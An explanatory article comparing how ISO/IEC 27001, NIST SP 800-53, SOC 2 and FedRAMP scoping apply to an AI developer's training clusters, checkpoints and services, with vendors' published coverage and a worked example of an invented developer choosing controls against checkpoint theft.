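# Applying ISO/IEC 27001, NIST SP 800-53 and SOC 2 to an AI developer's infrastructure

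## The three standards and what an AI developer has to protect

ISO/IEC 27001, NIST SP 800-53 and SOC 2 are general standards for information security. Companies use them to organise how they protect their computers and data, and to demonstrate that protection to customers, business partners and regulators who cannot inspect it themselves. All three apply to banks and hospitals as well as to companies that train AI models.

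Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means that nobody reads or copies information without permission, integrity means that nobody improperly alters it, and availability means that the people who need it can access it. The corresponding failures are theft, tampering and outage. A control is any checkable safeguard, technical or organisational, that an organisation puts in place against these failures. A lock on the server room is a control, and so is a rule that two engineers must approve every change to a program.

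An ISO/IEC 27001 audit ends in a certificate, NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue from which an organisation picks controls, and a SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's report. Corporate security pages tend to list the three together as if they were the same kind of thing.

### A certificate, a catalogue and a report

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) jointly publish and maintain ISO/IEC 27001, which descends from a 1999 British standard, BS 7799-2. It covers the information security management system (ISMS), meaning the policies, roles and review cycle an organisation uses to manage security risk. The current text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), sets out the requirements in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10, and an organisation must meet all of them to claim conformity.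 It has to decide what its ISMS covers, commit its leadership, assess its risks and choose how to treat them, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

Annex A lists 93 reference controls, grouped as organisational, people, physical and technological. The organisation records in its Statement of Applicability which controls it applies, which it leaves out, and why.

ISO/IEC 27001 certification is voluntary. A company that wants it hires an accredited certification body, which audits the ISMS and issues the certificate. According to *NIST 800-53 Certification*, a guide by the compliance vendor SaltyCloud, the certificate lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits in between. The certificate covers how the company manages risk, within the scope the company chose. ISO/IEC present the standard as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet its own security requirements,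 so two certified companies can differ widely in how well they resist theft.

The 2022 text is the third edition. It replaced the 2013 edition, which had 114 controls in 14 groups, and ISO (2024) later added an amendment on climate action. According to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001*, another vendor's guide, certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new edition, and accredited certificates for the old one ceased to be valid by then.

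ISO/IEC 27001 takes its definitions from the latest edition of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27000. IEC (2026) published a new edition on 3 July 2026. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) explains in *ISO/IEC 27000:2026* that the new edition is an overview and no longer a terminology document. A company that disagrees with its auditor about the meaning of a term may find that the term no longer has an official definition.

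The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, first issued SP 800-53 in 2005. The fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), likens its catalogue of controls to a toolbox. The controls fall into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, IR for incident response and SR for supply chain risk management.

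Many entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control AU-4, for example, requires an organisation to set aside enough storage for its audit records (logs of who did what on a system), but the organisation decides how long it must keep them. An optional enhancement, AU-4(1), requires it to move the records to a separate system at a frequency it also chooses. Assessors judge the control against the completed sentence, so a lax number makes the control easier to pass.

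US law makes the SP 800-53 controls mandatory for federal information systems, including those that contractors run for an agency. Other organisations, including AI developers that don't run systems for the government, may use them voluntarily. NIST does not audit organisations or issue certificates for SP 800-53, as SaltyCloud points out. The closest equivalent to a certificate is an authorisation, in which a federal official accepts the risk of operating a system. Cloud services can seek one through FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises them for federal use and builds on SP 800-53. Without an authorisation, a developer's claim to comply with SP 800-53 rests on its own judgement or that of an assessor it hired.

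The latest version of the catalogue is Release 5.2.0, which NIST (2025) issued on 27 August 2025 in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page last updated in July 2026, lists no newer release. Release 5.2.0 deals mainly with software updates and patches. It adds one control, SA-24, on designing systems that survive an attack and keep their critical functions going. It also adds two enhancements. NIST describes SA-15(13) as a defined format for security logs and SI-02(07) as a review to find the root cause when an update goes wrong. The 2020 PDF, which is still widely circulated, lacks all three additions. The release did not change NIST's baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, published separately in SP 800-53B.

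SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company that provides services to others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced it in 2011, and the Journal of Accountancy described it at the time as a way for organisations that outsource work to oversee their providers. The accountant reports against the Trust Services Criteria, set by an AICPA committee. The criteria cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) allows a report to cover any one category or several. The choice matters to an AI developer because model weights are both trade secrets and intellectual property. The security category covers theft of information in general, while the confidentiality category specifically covers information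 of these kinds.

The SOC 2 criteria are broad, and the company writes its own controls to meet them. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which describe its important characteristics, but the company doesn't have to address every one. Success depends on what the company has promised, because AICPA ties the objectives of a SOC 2 examination to the commitments that management makes to customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements.

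A SOC 2 examination produces a report, often a long one. AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) says the report contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management that its controls are effective, and the accountant's opinion on both. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one day. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months, and it includes the accountant's tests and their results. Only readers who know enough about the system, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators, may use the report, so most people who see "SOC 2" on a developer's website will never read it.

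The 2017 Trust Services Criteria are still current. AICPA revised their points of focus in 2022, and the accounting firm EY warned in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) that companies might have to change their controls as a result. In February 2026, AICPA announced proposals to update its attestation standards, the general rules for examinations such as SOC 2 (AICPA, 2026). The proposals do not replace the Trust Services Criteria, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

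Under all three standards, the company has a large say in what it protects and how strictly. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors work from the company's own risk assessment, SP 800-53 assessors work from the values it chose for the blanks in the controls, and SOC 2 accountants work from its promises. A developer that never listed its model weights as something to protect could in principle pass all three assessments.

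### The systems of an AI developer

The standards give little help in naming what an AI developer has to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a US think tank, concludes that the common standards suit the environments they were written for, which do not include AI training. One gap is that they do not define model weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. The analysis covers training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and its threat model includes capable states and sophisticated insiders. RAND, a research institute, has devised a separate scale of security levels for this kind of attacker.

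Much of an AI developer's value is in its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Weights that were expensive to train can still fit on a portable drive, since a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

Developers produce the weights on the **training cluster**, a group of servers with thousands of specialised chips (accelerators) that work together on one model and constantly exchange results over a fast internal network. A thief with access to the cluster can reach the weights, the training data and the developer's methods in one place. Tampering may do more lasting harm, since someone who alters the data or code can plant a flaw that is discovered only after release, if at all. An outage leaves very expensive chips idle. The Foundation for American Innovation notes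 that this cost also complicates the response to an attack, because defenders who want to isolate a suspect server may have to stop a training run worth far more than the server.

A large training run can last for months, and machines fail along the way, so the cluster saves checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the model's state from which engineers can restart. **Checkpoint storage** is hard to protect because recovery requires several easily accessible copies, while keeping the model secret requires few copies with tightly restricted access. A thief who gets a checkpoint has a copy of the model without needing to break into the cluster, and a saboteur who alters one corrupts all later training that builds on it. If the storage fails together with the cluster, the developer loses all progress since the last surviving copy, which may be an hour's work or the whole run.

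Administrators control the cluster through the **management plane**, which includes the orchestration software that assigns jobs to machines, the systems that distribute firmware (the low-level software inside hardware), and the baseboard management controllers. A baseboard management controller is a small extra computer in each server that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely, even when its main operating system is down. An intruder with the same access works beneath that operating system, where most security software can't detect them. A thief would mainly find credentials here, but those credentials give access to nearly everything else. A doctored firmware update can reach thousands of servers, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management plane can cascade across a cluster. An outage of the management plane leaves staff unable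 to direct or repair the servers, even if the servers themselves still work.

**Research machines**, the laptops, workstations and small clusters on which staff write code and try out ideas, look much like any other company's IT, but they can give an attacker a way into more sensitive systems. A researcher's laptop may hold training code, unpublished results and the login for the training cluster, so stealing the laptop, or a password typed into it, can be the first step towards stealing the model weights. A malicious change to shared code made on one of these machines can also end up in the next training run. Outages do the least harm here, because people lose only some days of work.

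Customers reach the finished model through an app or a programming interface. This **customer-facing service** runs on many servers, often in several places, and each group of servers holds its own copy of the weights in memory. The weights have moved from one guarded site to many, on machines that constantly process input from strangers. These servers also handle customers' prompts and documents, and if someone steals those, the developer has broken its promises to other people as well as lost its own property. An attacker could also tamper with the service by replacing the model or switching off its safety filters. Of these failures, the public notices an outage first, because every product built on the model stops working.

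Any of these systems may run in a **rented data centre**, where a cloud company owns the building and often administers the hardware and its firmware. The developer cannot check the company's security controls itself and has to rely on its certificates and reports. An insider at the cloud company could copy weights or tamper with firmware without using any of the developer's accounts. A power failure or contract dispute can also take away capacity that the developer cannot quickly replace.

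### Two EU laws

Certification is voluntary, but a developer must comply with any law that applies to it. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in certain sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers, to manage their security risks and report significant incidents. National authorities supervise these organisations, and watch "essential entities" more closely than "important entities". The Cyber Resilience Act covers products. Manufacturers that sell software or connected hardware in the EU must design it securely and deal with its vulnerabilities throughout a support period. They can assess the conformity of most products themselves, but an independent body must assess some riskier kinds.

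| Instrument | Subject of the judgement | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The management system for information security | An accredited certification body | A certificate |
| NIST SP 800-53 | The controls of a particular system | The organisation or an assessor; for federal use, also a federal official | Assessment findings; for federal use, an authorisation; no certificate |
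| SOC 2 | The company's own controls, against the Trust Services Criteria | An independent certified public accountant | A report with an opinion, for a restricted readership |
| NIS2 Directive | An organisation's risk management and incident reporting | National authorities | Supervision, with orders and fines for failings |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product with digital elements | The manufacturer or an independent body; market surveillance authorities can check afterwards | A declaration of conformity and the CE marking; orders and fines for failings |

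## Deciding which systems the assessment covers

Before an auditor tests anything, the company has to settle the scope, which is the set of systems, sites and people that the audit will cover. A system outside the scope can be badly protected without changing the result. Under all three standards, the company proposes the scope, within limits that differ by standard. It has no such choice under the two EU laws, which specify what they cover.

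### How each standard draws the line

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the company to set the boundaries of its ISMS. American audit firm Schellman's *How to Scope Your ISO 27001 Certification* lists what the company must consider: the internal and external issues it faces, the requirements of interested parties, and its dependence on other organisations' work. A developer can consider all of these and still exclude its training cluster from the ISMS.

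An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lists its scope, though often not on the page people see. EY CertifyPoint (2025), a certification body, reissued a certificate whose front page names Google LLC, followed by an asterisk. The back pages limit it to 27 advertising and analytics products, to enterprise customers, and to a list of data centres and offices that runs over five pages. All 93 Annex A controls are in scope, but only for those products, so the certificate is no evidence about Gemini, Google's AI model.

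Companies can also define a scope by infrastructure or by department. An expired certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2024) covered common infrastructure at named Google data centres. Schellman certified the software company OneTrust with a scope that covers its research and development team. An AI developer could likewise include its training cluster or research staff in the scope.

A SOC 2 examination covers a "system" that management describes in writing. AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) sets the criteria for that description. There are nine, according to *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), a summary by the accounting firm Plante Moran, and one requires the company to disclose its principal commitments to customers. This links the scope to the service the company provides. If a developer promises API customers that it will keep their prompts private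 and its service running, the systems that fulfil those promises belong in the description, but a training cluster that never touches customer data has no obvious place in it.

Management can narrow a SOC 2 report further by choosing which trust services categories it covers. If management leaves out confidentiality, the accountant gives no opinion on the category that best fits model weights.

The AICPA also has a broader product, the cybersecurity risk management examination. According to an AICPA comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022), the description for this examination must address every control in the organisation's cybersecurity programme, including those that suppliers operate. The AI developers discussed below advertise SOC 2 reports instead.

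An assessment against NIST SP 800-53 covers everything inside the authorization boundary. FedRAMP is replacing its older boundary guidance for cloud services with what the National Law Review, reporting on the draft, quoted as "a simple and reasonable test". Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include everything that is likely to handle federal customer data or likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An earlier draft, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), included staff and company policies in the scope as well as hardware and code. Software that an agency installs on its own machines, and that the provider doesn't fully manage, is out of scope. The provider applies the test and documents the result.

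The test concerns the customer's data, so a provider need not include a system merely because it holds model weights, which a thief could copy without seeing any federal documents. Tampering is a harder case, because if someone sabotaged a model during training and an agency then used it to edit records, the damage would reach federal data. A strict reader of the rule might therefore include the training cluster. The rule doesn't mention training, so the provider must decide whether to include the cluster and defend its decision to an assessor.

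### FedRAMP's old and new routes

FedRAMP runs two types of approval concurrently, Rev5 and 20x. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that Rev5, named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, is the approach the programme has used since it began in 2011, while 20x dates from 2025. A company may advertise only "FedRAMP" approval without specifying which type it has.

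A 20x provider works from Key Security Indicators, which summarise security capabilities in line with SP 800-53. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) requires the provider to apply all of them to everything in scope. Software can often check the indicators directly from a system's settings. FedRAMP certifies 20x services itself, so a provider no longer needs a federal agency to sponsor it. Schellman calls the old sponsor requirement one of the biggest barriers to entering the federal market.

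The 2026 rules also changed the vocabulary. FedRAMP now uses "certification" where older documents use "authorization", although each agency still decides whether to use a service. According to another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, Classes A to D replace the Low, Moderate and High levels, and obligations increase with each class. FedRAMP's marketplace pairs Class C with Moderate.

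FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says that Class B and Class C applications under 20x open on 31 August 2026. FedScoop reported that Class D, the equivalent of High, is due only for a pilot in the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). For now, Rev5 is the established route to High. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least 31 December 2028.

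The new scope test has applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026. It becomes compulsory for new Rev5 certifications on 1 January 2027, and providers that already hold either certification must apply it from their first assessment after that date. Two FedRAMP-approved products may therefore have boundaries drawn under different rules.

### Rented clouds and data centres

Most developers rent at least part of their infrastructure. An auditor of the developer does not automatically get to inspect the landlord.

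The SOC 2 term for a supplier of this kind is "subservice organisation". Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* reserves the term for suppliers whose controls the company needs in order to meet the criteria. The term therefore covers a data-centre host but not a caterer.

Management can treat such a supplier in two ways. With the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's controls and the accountant tests them. This requires the supplier's cooperation. Lorraine calls the method uncommon in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page from a compliance vendor. The carve-out method excludes the supplier's controls from both the description and the testing, as Schellman explains.

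A supplier's controls are still necessary when the supplier is carved out. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* points out that the company meets the criteria only in combination with those controls. The accountant's opinion on a developer's service therefore depends on assumptions, for example that the host keeps strangers out of the building. A careful reader will look for these assumptions in the report. The customer has a matching set of controls to operate, which Openlane's *Audit Principles and Concepts* calls complementary user entity controls. A typical one is closing the accounts of employees who leave.

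The customer then has to obtain the host's SOC 2 report and check that it covers the right building and months, and that the host runs the controls the developer assumed. The host may also have carved out its own suppliers. If the host runs the management plane, a carve-out can also remove that layer from the audit.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the developer does not certify its host. The auditor can examine how the developer selects and supervises the host, because clause 4.3 requires the developer to consider such dependencies, but the host's building falls under the host's own ISMS. Under FedRAMP's current scope rule, the provider must document each outside resource that could affect federal customer data, including how and why it uses the resource and what it does to reduce the risk.

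### What the developers publish

Of the AI developers covered here, OpenAI publishes the most detailed list of which products its audits cover. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight enterprise products and shows which of three audits cover each one. The audits are for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. Six products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex, are covered by all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are each covered by two. The list does not include the consumer version of ChatGPT or OpenAI's training systems.

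OpenAI's other pages don't fully match the table. *Security & privacy* ties the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate only to the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. One of the two pages may be out of date. The certificate, which is publicly viewable on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, would show which services it covers. The latest SOC 2 report, which customers can request there, runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers every trust category except processing integrity.

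The only item on OpenAI's list of accreditations that mentions models is its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers its consumer and business "products and models". ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI responsibly, and a certificate for it doesn't show that anyone tested the security of a training cluster.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. In the July table, the FedRAMP marks are on separate government versions of the two products, which agencies reach through their own workspace or endpoint. OpenAI also writes about narrowing the gap between its FedRAMP and commercial products. A company that buys the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise may therefore not be getting the authorized version. Agencies can ask to see the assessment scope, but it is not on a public page.

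Anthropic has instead reached government customers through other companies' authorized environments. Its *Claude for government* describes a product that runs inside the FedRAMP High boundary of Palantir, a data-analytics company, and the FedRAMP Marketplace lists the product under Palantir's name. Claude Enterprise and Anthropic's API have no FedRAMP authorization of their own. Anthropic is seeking one for Claude Enterprise at the Moderate level through 20x and has "in process" status, with no confirmed date. Anthropic also points out that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that a model is only a component running inside one, which buyers often miss. The same Claude model can therefore be in an authorized environment when an agency uses it through Amazon's government cloud, but not when a company calls Anthropic's API directly.

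An assessment boundary can also run through a single product, as it does in Claude for Government. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the model and the web search service run inside the boundary, but the search provider is outside it, so every search query leaves the boundary. Conversations are stored on the user's computer, where the agency has to protect them.

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products, but provides no table showing which products each one covers. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (April 2026) places Claude's enterprise and API services in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". "Production" normally means the systems that serve customers, and it is unclear from the wording whether the same assessment covers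 any training systems.

Google Cloud (2026) publishes a very long list of covered services, last changed on 16 July. The Gemini app, Gemini Enterprise and the generative AI service on Vertex AI all fall under both Google's ISO/IEC 27001 certification and its SOC 2 report. So do general services such as Compute Engine, which rents out computers. A customer can therefore learn more about the underlying cloud from this list than from OpenAI's table, but it still lists only products that Google sells. Coverage can also differ within a product family. Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls*, which covers Gemini Enterprise, lists AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, as an exception to FedRAMP coverage.

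Smaller developers publish much less. Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* answers yes but names no products. xAI's *Security* (2026) describes the company as "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre. xAI's Grok also appears in a public security registry, but Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows only a yes-or-no questionnaire, which is not an audit. OpenAI is listed in the same registry, and its security page describes its products as "evaluated" by the registry, although the badge beside that description reads "Self-Assessment".

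An outsider can't tell from these product lists whether a developer's training systems share the audited controls. They may well share them. For example, if a company uses one sign-in system for all its staff, the system that the auditor tested for the API also protects the training cluster. But researchers may instead work on separate accounts under looser rules, because no auditor checks those accounts.

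### One developer, four systems

Fernhill, an invented AI developer, sells access to its model through an API and runs a separate copy of the API for federal agencies. It trains new models on a cluster of its own servers. The cluster and the API servers are in a data centre that Fernhill rents from a hosting company, whose staff control the doors, power and cooling. Researchers write code on laptops and log in to the cluster from them.

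Fernhill has a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its API, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for "the management system supporting the API", and a FedRAMP certification. The table shows which systems each would probably cover, based on the scope rules and how real developers word their claims.

| System | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | FedRAMP certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer API | Yes | Yes | Only the government copy |
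| Training cluster | No, unless the system description includes it | No, unless the scope statement includes it | Probably not; Fernhill must judge whether it is likely to affect federal customer data |
| Research laptops | Only if they can also reach the API's servers | Partly, if the certified system includes company-wide laptop rules | Only if they are likely to handle or affect federal customer data |
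| Rented data centre | Carved out; the accountant does not test the host's controls | Only Fernhill's management of the host | Fernhill documents the host's services and the risks; the host may have its own certification |

Suppose an intruder tricks a researcher into installing a malicious program, takes the login from the researcher's laptop, enters the cluster and copies a checkpoint. Fernhill has lost its most valuable asset, yet the SOC 2 report, the certificate and the FedRAMP certification may all have been accurate, because the theft involved none of the systems they covered.

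Fernhill could formally close much of this gap by adding "the training of models" to its ISO scope statement. The auditor would then have to examine the cluster and the laptops, which would cost more and probably reveal more problems. Customers mostly ask what happens to their own data, so Fernhill has little commercial reason to make this change.

### Questions to ask about a claim of certification

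The word "certified" on a website is a reason to ask for the document behind it. These questions will usually show how much it covers:

- What is the document? It may be an ISO certificate, a Type 1 or Type 2 report, a FedRAMP certification or a questionnaire that the company filled in itself.
- Which products, sites and departments does the scope include? On an ISO certificate, the answer may be on the back pages.
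- Does the scope mention model training, checkpoint storage or research staff? If not, do those systems run under the same controls, and has anyone independent checked?
- Which trust categories does the SOC 2 report cover, and when did its period end?
- Which suppliers did the company carve out? Has it read their reports, and do those cover the data centres it actually uses?
- Who administers the firmware and the management plane, and does any audit include them?
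- Whose FedRAMP boundary is it, and does it contain the version of the product on offer? The FedRAMP Marketplace shows the type, path and class of each listing.
- Which controls does the company expect its customers to run themselves?

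## Choosing the controls

After settling the scope, a company must choose which controls to run within it. Under ISO/IEC 27001, it selects them based on its own risks. NIST offers ready-made lists to adapt, and for SOC 2 the company writes its own controls to meet published criteria.

To compare the procedures, suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, has brought its training cluster into the scope of all three assessments and is now considering the risk that an attacker steals an engineer's login, signs in to the cluster and copies a checkpoint. The password is correct and the engineer has permission to read checkpoints, so the login itself looks normal.

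### ISO/IEC 27001: starting from risks

Under clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, the company first decides how much risk it will accept and how to assess risks so that repeat assessments give comparable results. It then lists the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, uses these to determine the level of risk, and compares that level with what it has decided to accept.

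The standard doesn't prescribe a scale. Many companies score consequences and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Fernhill gives the stolen checkpoint a 5 for consequences, since it cannot take back a copied model, and a 3 for likelihood. The result is 15, and Fernhill has decided to accept no risk that scores above 8.

Fernhill must therefore treat the risk. The usual options are to reduce a risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, share it, for example with an insurer, or accept it. Fernhill won't stop training models, and an insurance payment would not make the weights secret again, so it chooses to reduce the risk.

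Next, Fernhill determines which controls it needs. *ISO 27001 SoA with custom controls* (Hinson, 2025) explains that companies may design controls themselves or take them from any source. In practice, they often choose only from Annex A. Fernhill picks three controls: engineers must sign in with a hardware key as well as a password, only a short list of people may read checkpoints, and the storage system blocks any large copy to a machine outside the cluster until a second person approves it.

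Fernhill compares its list with Annex A only at this point, to check that it hasn't overlooked anything. Its three controls correspond to 8.5 (secure authentication), 8.3 (information access restriction) and 8.12 (data leakage prevention), as worded in *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls*, a copy of the Annex A list from the security company Dispel. Control 8.16 also requires monitoring for anomalous behaviour, and Fernhill doesn't monitor its checkpoint storage, so it adds an alert. The certification body DQS counts 8.12 and 8.16 among the 11 controls new in the 2022 edition, so a company that carried over its old Statement of Applicability without a fresh comparison could have missed both.

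Fernhill records the outcome in its Statement of Applicability, along with whether each control is in place yet. A control can appear in the document before it exists, so a customer who obtains a copy should check the implementation status. Fernhill also writes a risk treatment plan. The risk owner, here the head of training, approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

The company has to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. A new model that is worth far more to a thief than the last one is a good reason for an AI developer to repeat it.

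An auditor can challenge a plainly unrealistic likelihood estimate, but the standard doesn't limit how much risk a company may accept. If Fernhill had set its threshold for acceptable risk at 15, it could have accepted the risk of theft and added no controls for it.

### NIST SP 800-53: starting from a baseline

A company that uses NIST's baselines first rates the harm that a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) calls this rule the "high water mark" and justifies it on the grounds that a failure in one respect usually ends up affecting the others. Fernhill rates its cluster high for confidentiality and integrity and moderate for availability, so the cluster is a high-impact system.

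A moderate rating stands for serious harm and a high rating for severe or catastrophic harm. A private developer that uses the catalogue voluntarily has no federal official to question its rating, and a lower rating means fewer controls to pay for.

The rating determines the baseline. The totals below come from cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an online index of the catalogue. They count each enhancement separately, so they are not comparable with the 93 controls in Annex A. The last column shows some of the protections against the stolen login that each level adds.

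| Baseline | Controls and enhancements | Of which access control | Added protection against the stolen login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | 11 | Multi-factor authentication |
| Moderate | 287 | 39 | Least privilege (AC-6), separation of duties (AC-5), logs of privileged actions (AC-6(9)) |
| High | 370 | 46 | Monitoring of accounts for atypical usage (AC-2(12)) |

The compliance vendor Secureframe points out that the Low baseline already includes multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity beyond a password. If Fernhill had rated its cluster moderate, its baseline would have lacked AC-2(12), the control aimed most directly at unusual use of a valid login.

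The company then tailors the baseline to its system. NIST requires it to account for every control and record the reason for each removal. For example, the company can remove wireless controls for a cluster with no wireless network. A system can also inherit a control that another part of the company runs, such as a company-wide sign-in service. If a control is impractical, the company can replace it with a compensating control that gives comparable protection. A small organisation might use more frequent audits in place of separation of duties.

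Fernhill's cluster is a high-impact system only because of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. Fernhill may therefore use the Moderate versions of controls that serve only availability, if its risk assessment supports the choice and the change doesn't weaken the protection of security-relevant information. One of these controls is CP-7, which covers alternate processing sites. Using the Moderate version could spare Fernhill the cost of keeping a second site ready for use.

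Fernhill also has to fill in the blanks the catalogue leaves in its controls. AC-2(12) has two, one for the kind of atypical usage to look for and one for the people who receive the reports. Fernhill enters "reading more than one checkpoint a day outside a scheduled job" and "the security engineer on duty". Entering "repeated failed sign-ins" in the first blank would also complete the control, but the attacker in this example has the right password and would not set off the alert.

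Finally, Fernhill adds controls that the baseline lacks. NIST's baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who pursue one target for a long time. NIST expects organisations that face either to need additional controls, and a leading AI developer plausibly faces both. Fernhill adds AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve a sensitive action, and SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). Even the High baseline omits these two controls. Until NIST completes the AI overlays it has outlined (NIST, 2026), developers have to identify most such controls themselves.

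The system security plan records the controls, the values and the reasons for every change, and the responsible officials approve it.

### SOC 2: starting from criteria

AICPA's *Mapping* (2018) calls the Trust Services Criteria "outcome-based". Management has to identify the risks that could keep the company from meeting its objectives, and then write controls to address those risks.

The SOC 2 risk assessment resembles the one in ISO/IEC 27001. According to EY, the points of focus, as revised in 2022, cover threats, vulnerabilities, the likelihood and size of the harm, and the risk that remains after controls. The main difference is that the objectives in SOC 2 include the company's promises to customers.

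Three criteria in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) apply directly to the stolen login. CC6.1 requires the company to restrict access to protected information through its software and systems, CC6.7 requires it to limit who can move or remove information, and CC7.2 requires it to monitor its systems for anomalies that could indicate a malicious act. The revised points of focus also encourage companies to consider every type of account, including the service accounts that programs use. Service accounts matter on a training cluster because programs read and write checkpoints there all day.

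Fernhill writes this control and adds it to management's list of controls: "Engineers sign in to the training cluster with a hardware key. Each quarter, the head of training reviews who can read checkpoints and removes anyone who no longer needs to."

The criteria don't require a quarterly review. The accountant has to judge whether the control is suitable for meeting them, and could object to a review every five years but might well accept a yearly one.

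### What the choice of standard changes

The table gives one control from each procedure. Fernhill would need several controls in practice. It could have arrived at any of those in the table under any of the standards.

| Standard | Control for the stolen login | What determines how strict it is | Where Fernhill records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Storage blocks large copies out of the cluster until a second person approves | Fernhill's own limit on acceptable risk | Statement of Applicability and risk treatment plan |
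| NIST SP 800-53 | AC-2(12): an alert goes to the security engineer on duty when an account reads more than one checkpoint a day outside a scheduled job | NIST's wording and Fernhill's values for the blanks | System security plan |
| SOC 2 | Hardware keys for sign-in and a quarterly review of who can read checkpoints | Fernhill's objectives and promises, and the accountant's judgement | Management's list of controls, which the Type 2 report reproduces |

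How strict ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 are depends mostly on the company. NIST SP 800-53 specifies more of the wording of each control, so a company has less room to satisfy one with something only loosely related. For example, under control 8.16 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, a company could monitor its network traffic and pay little attention to individual accounts, whereas NIST's AC-2(12) specifically requires it to monitor accounts.

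SP 800-53 often lets the company set values such as review intervals, just as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 do. Control 5.18 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 requires the company to review access rights in line with its own policy. NIST's AC-6(7), which is included from the Moderate baseline up, requires a review of users' privileges but leaves the interval blank. Unless a law, a contract or a government programme prescribes the value, a company could write "every three years" and still have a complete control. Anyone comparing two developers that both follow SP 800-53 therefore needs to know the values each chose as well as the baseline.

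### One set of controls for all three

A company that needs more than one of these assessments usually writes each control once and labels it with the matching requirement in each standard. Fernhill could label its alert on unusual checkpoint reads with 8.16 for ISO/IEC 27001, AC-2(12) for NIST SP 800-53 and CC7.2 for SOC 2. The same alert records would then serve as evidence in all three assessments.

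Published mappings help match labels across standards. The AICPA has mapped its criteria to ISO/IEC 27001, and its *Get mappings relevant to the trust services criteria* (2020) offers members mappings to other frameworks. Another approach is to map every standard to one central catalogue. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) AICPA 2017 Trust Services Criteria (TSC)* (2024) does this for SOC 2 using a NIST method, and the Secure Controls Framework released an updated version on 27 March 2026.

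The NIST method allows three ways of comparing two requirements: by their wording, by their meaning, or by what happens when someone carries them out. It then classifies the relationship as one of five types: the requirements are equal, the first contains the second, the second contains the first, they overlap, or they have nothing in common. A two-column spreadsheet loses this information because it shows a perfect match and a slight overlap in the same way.

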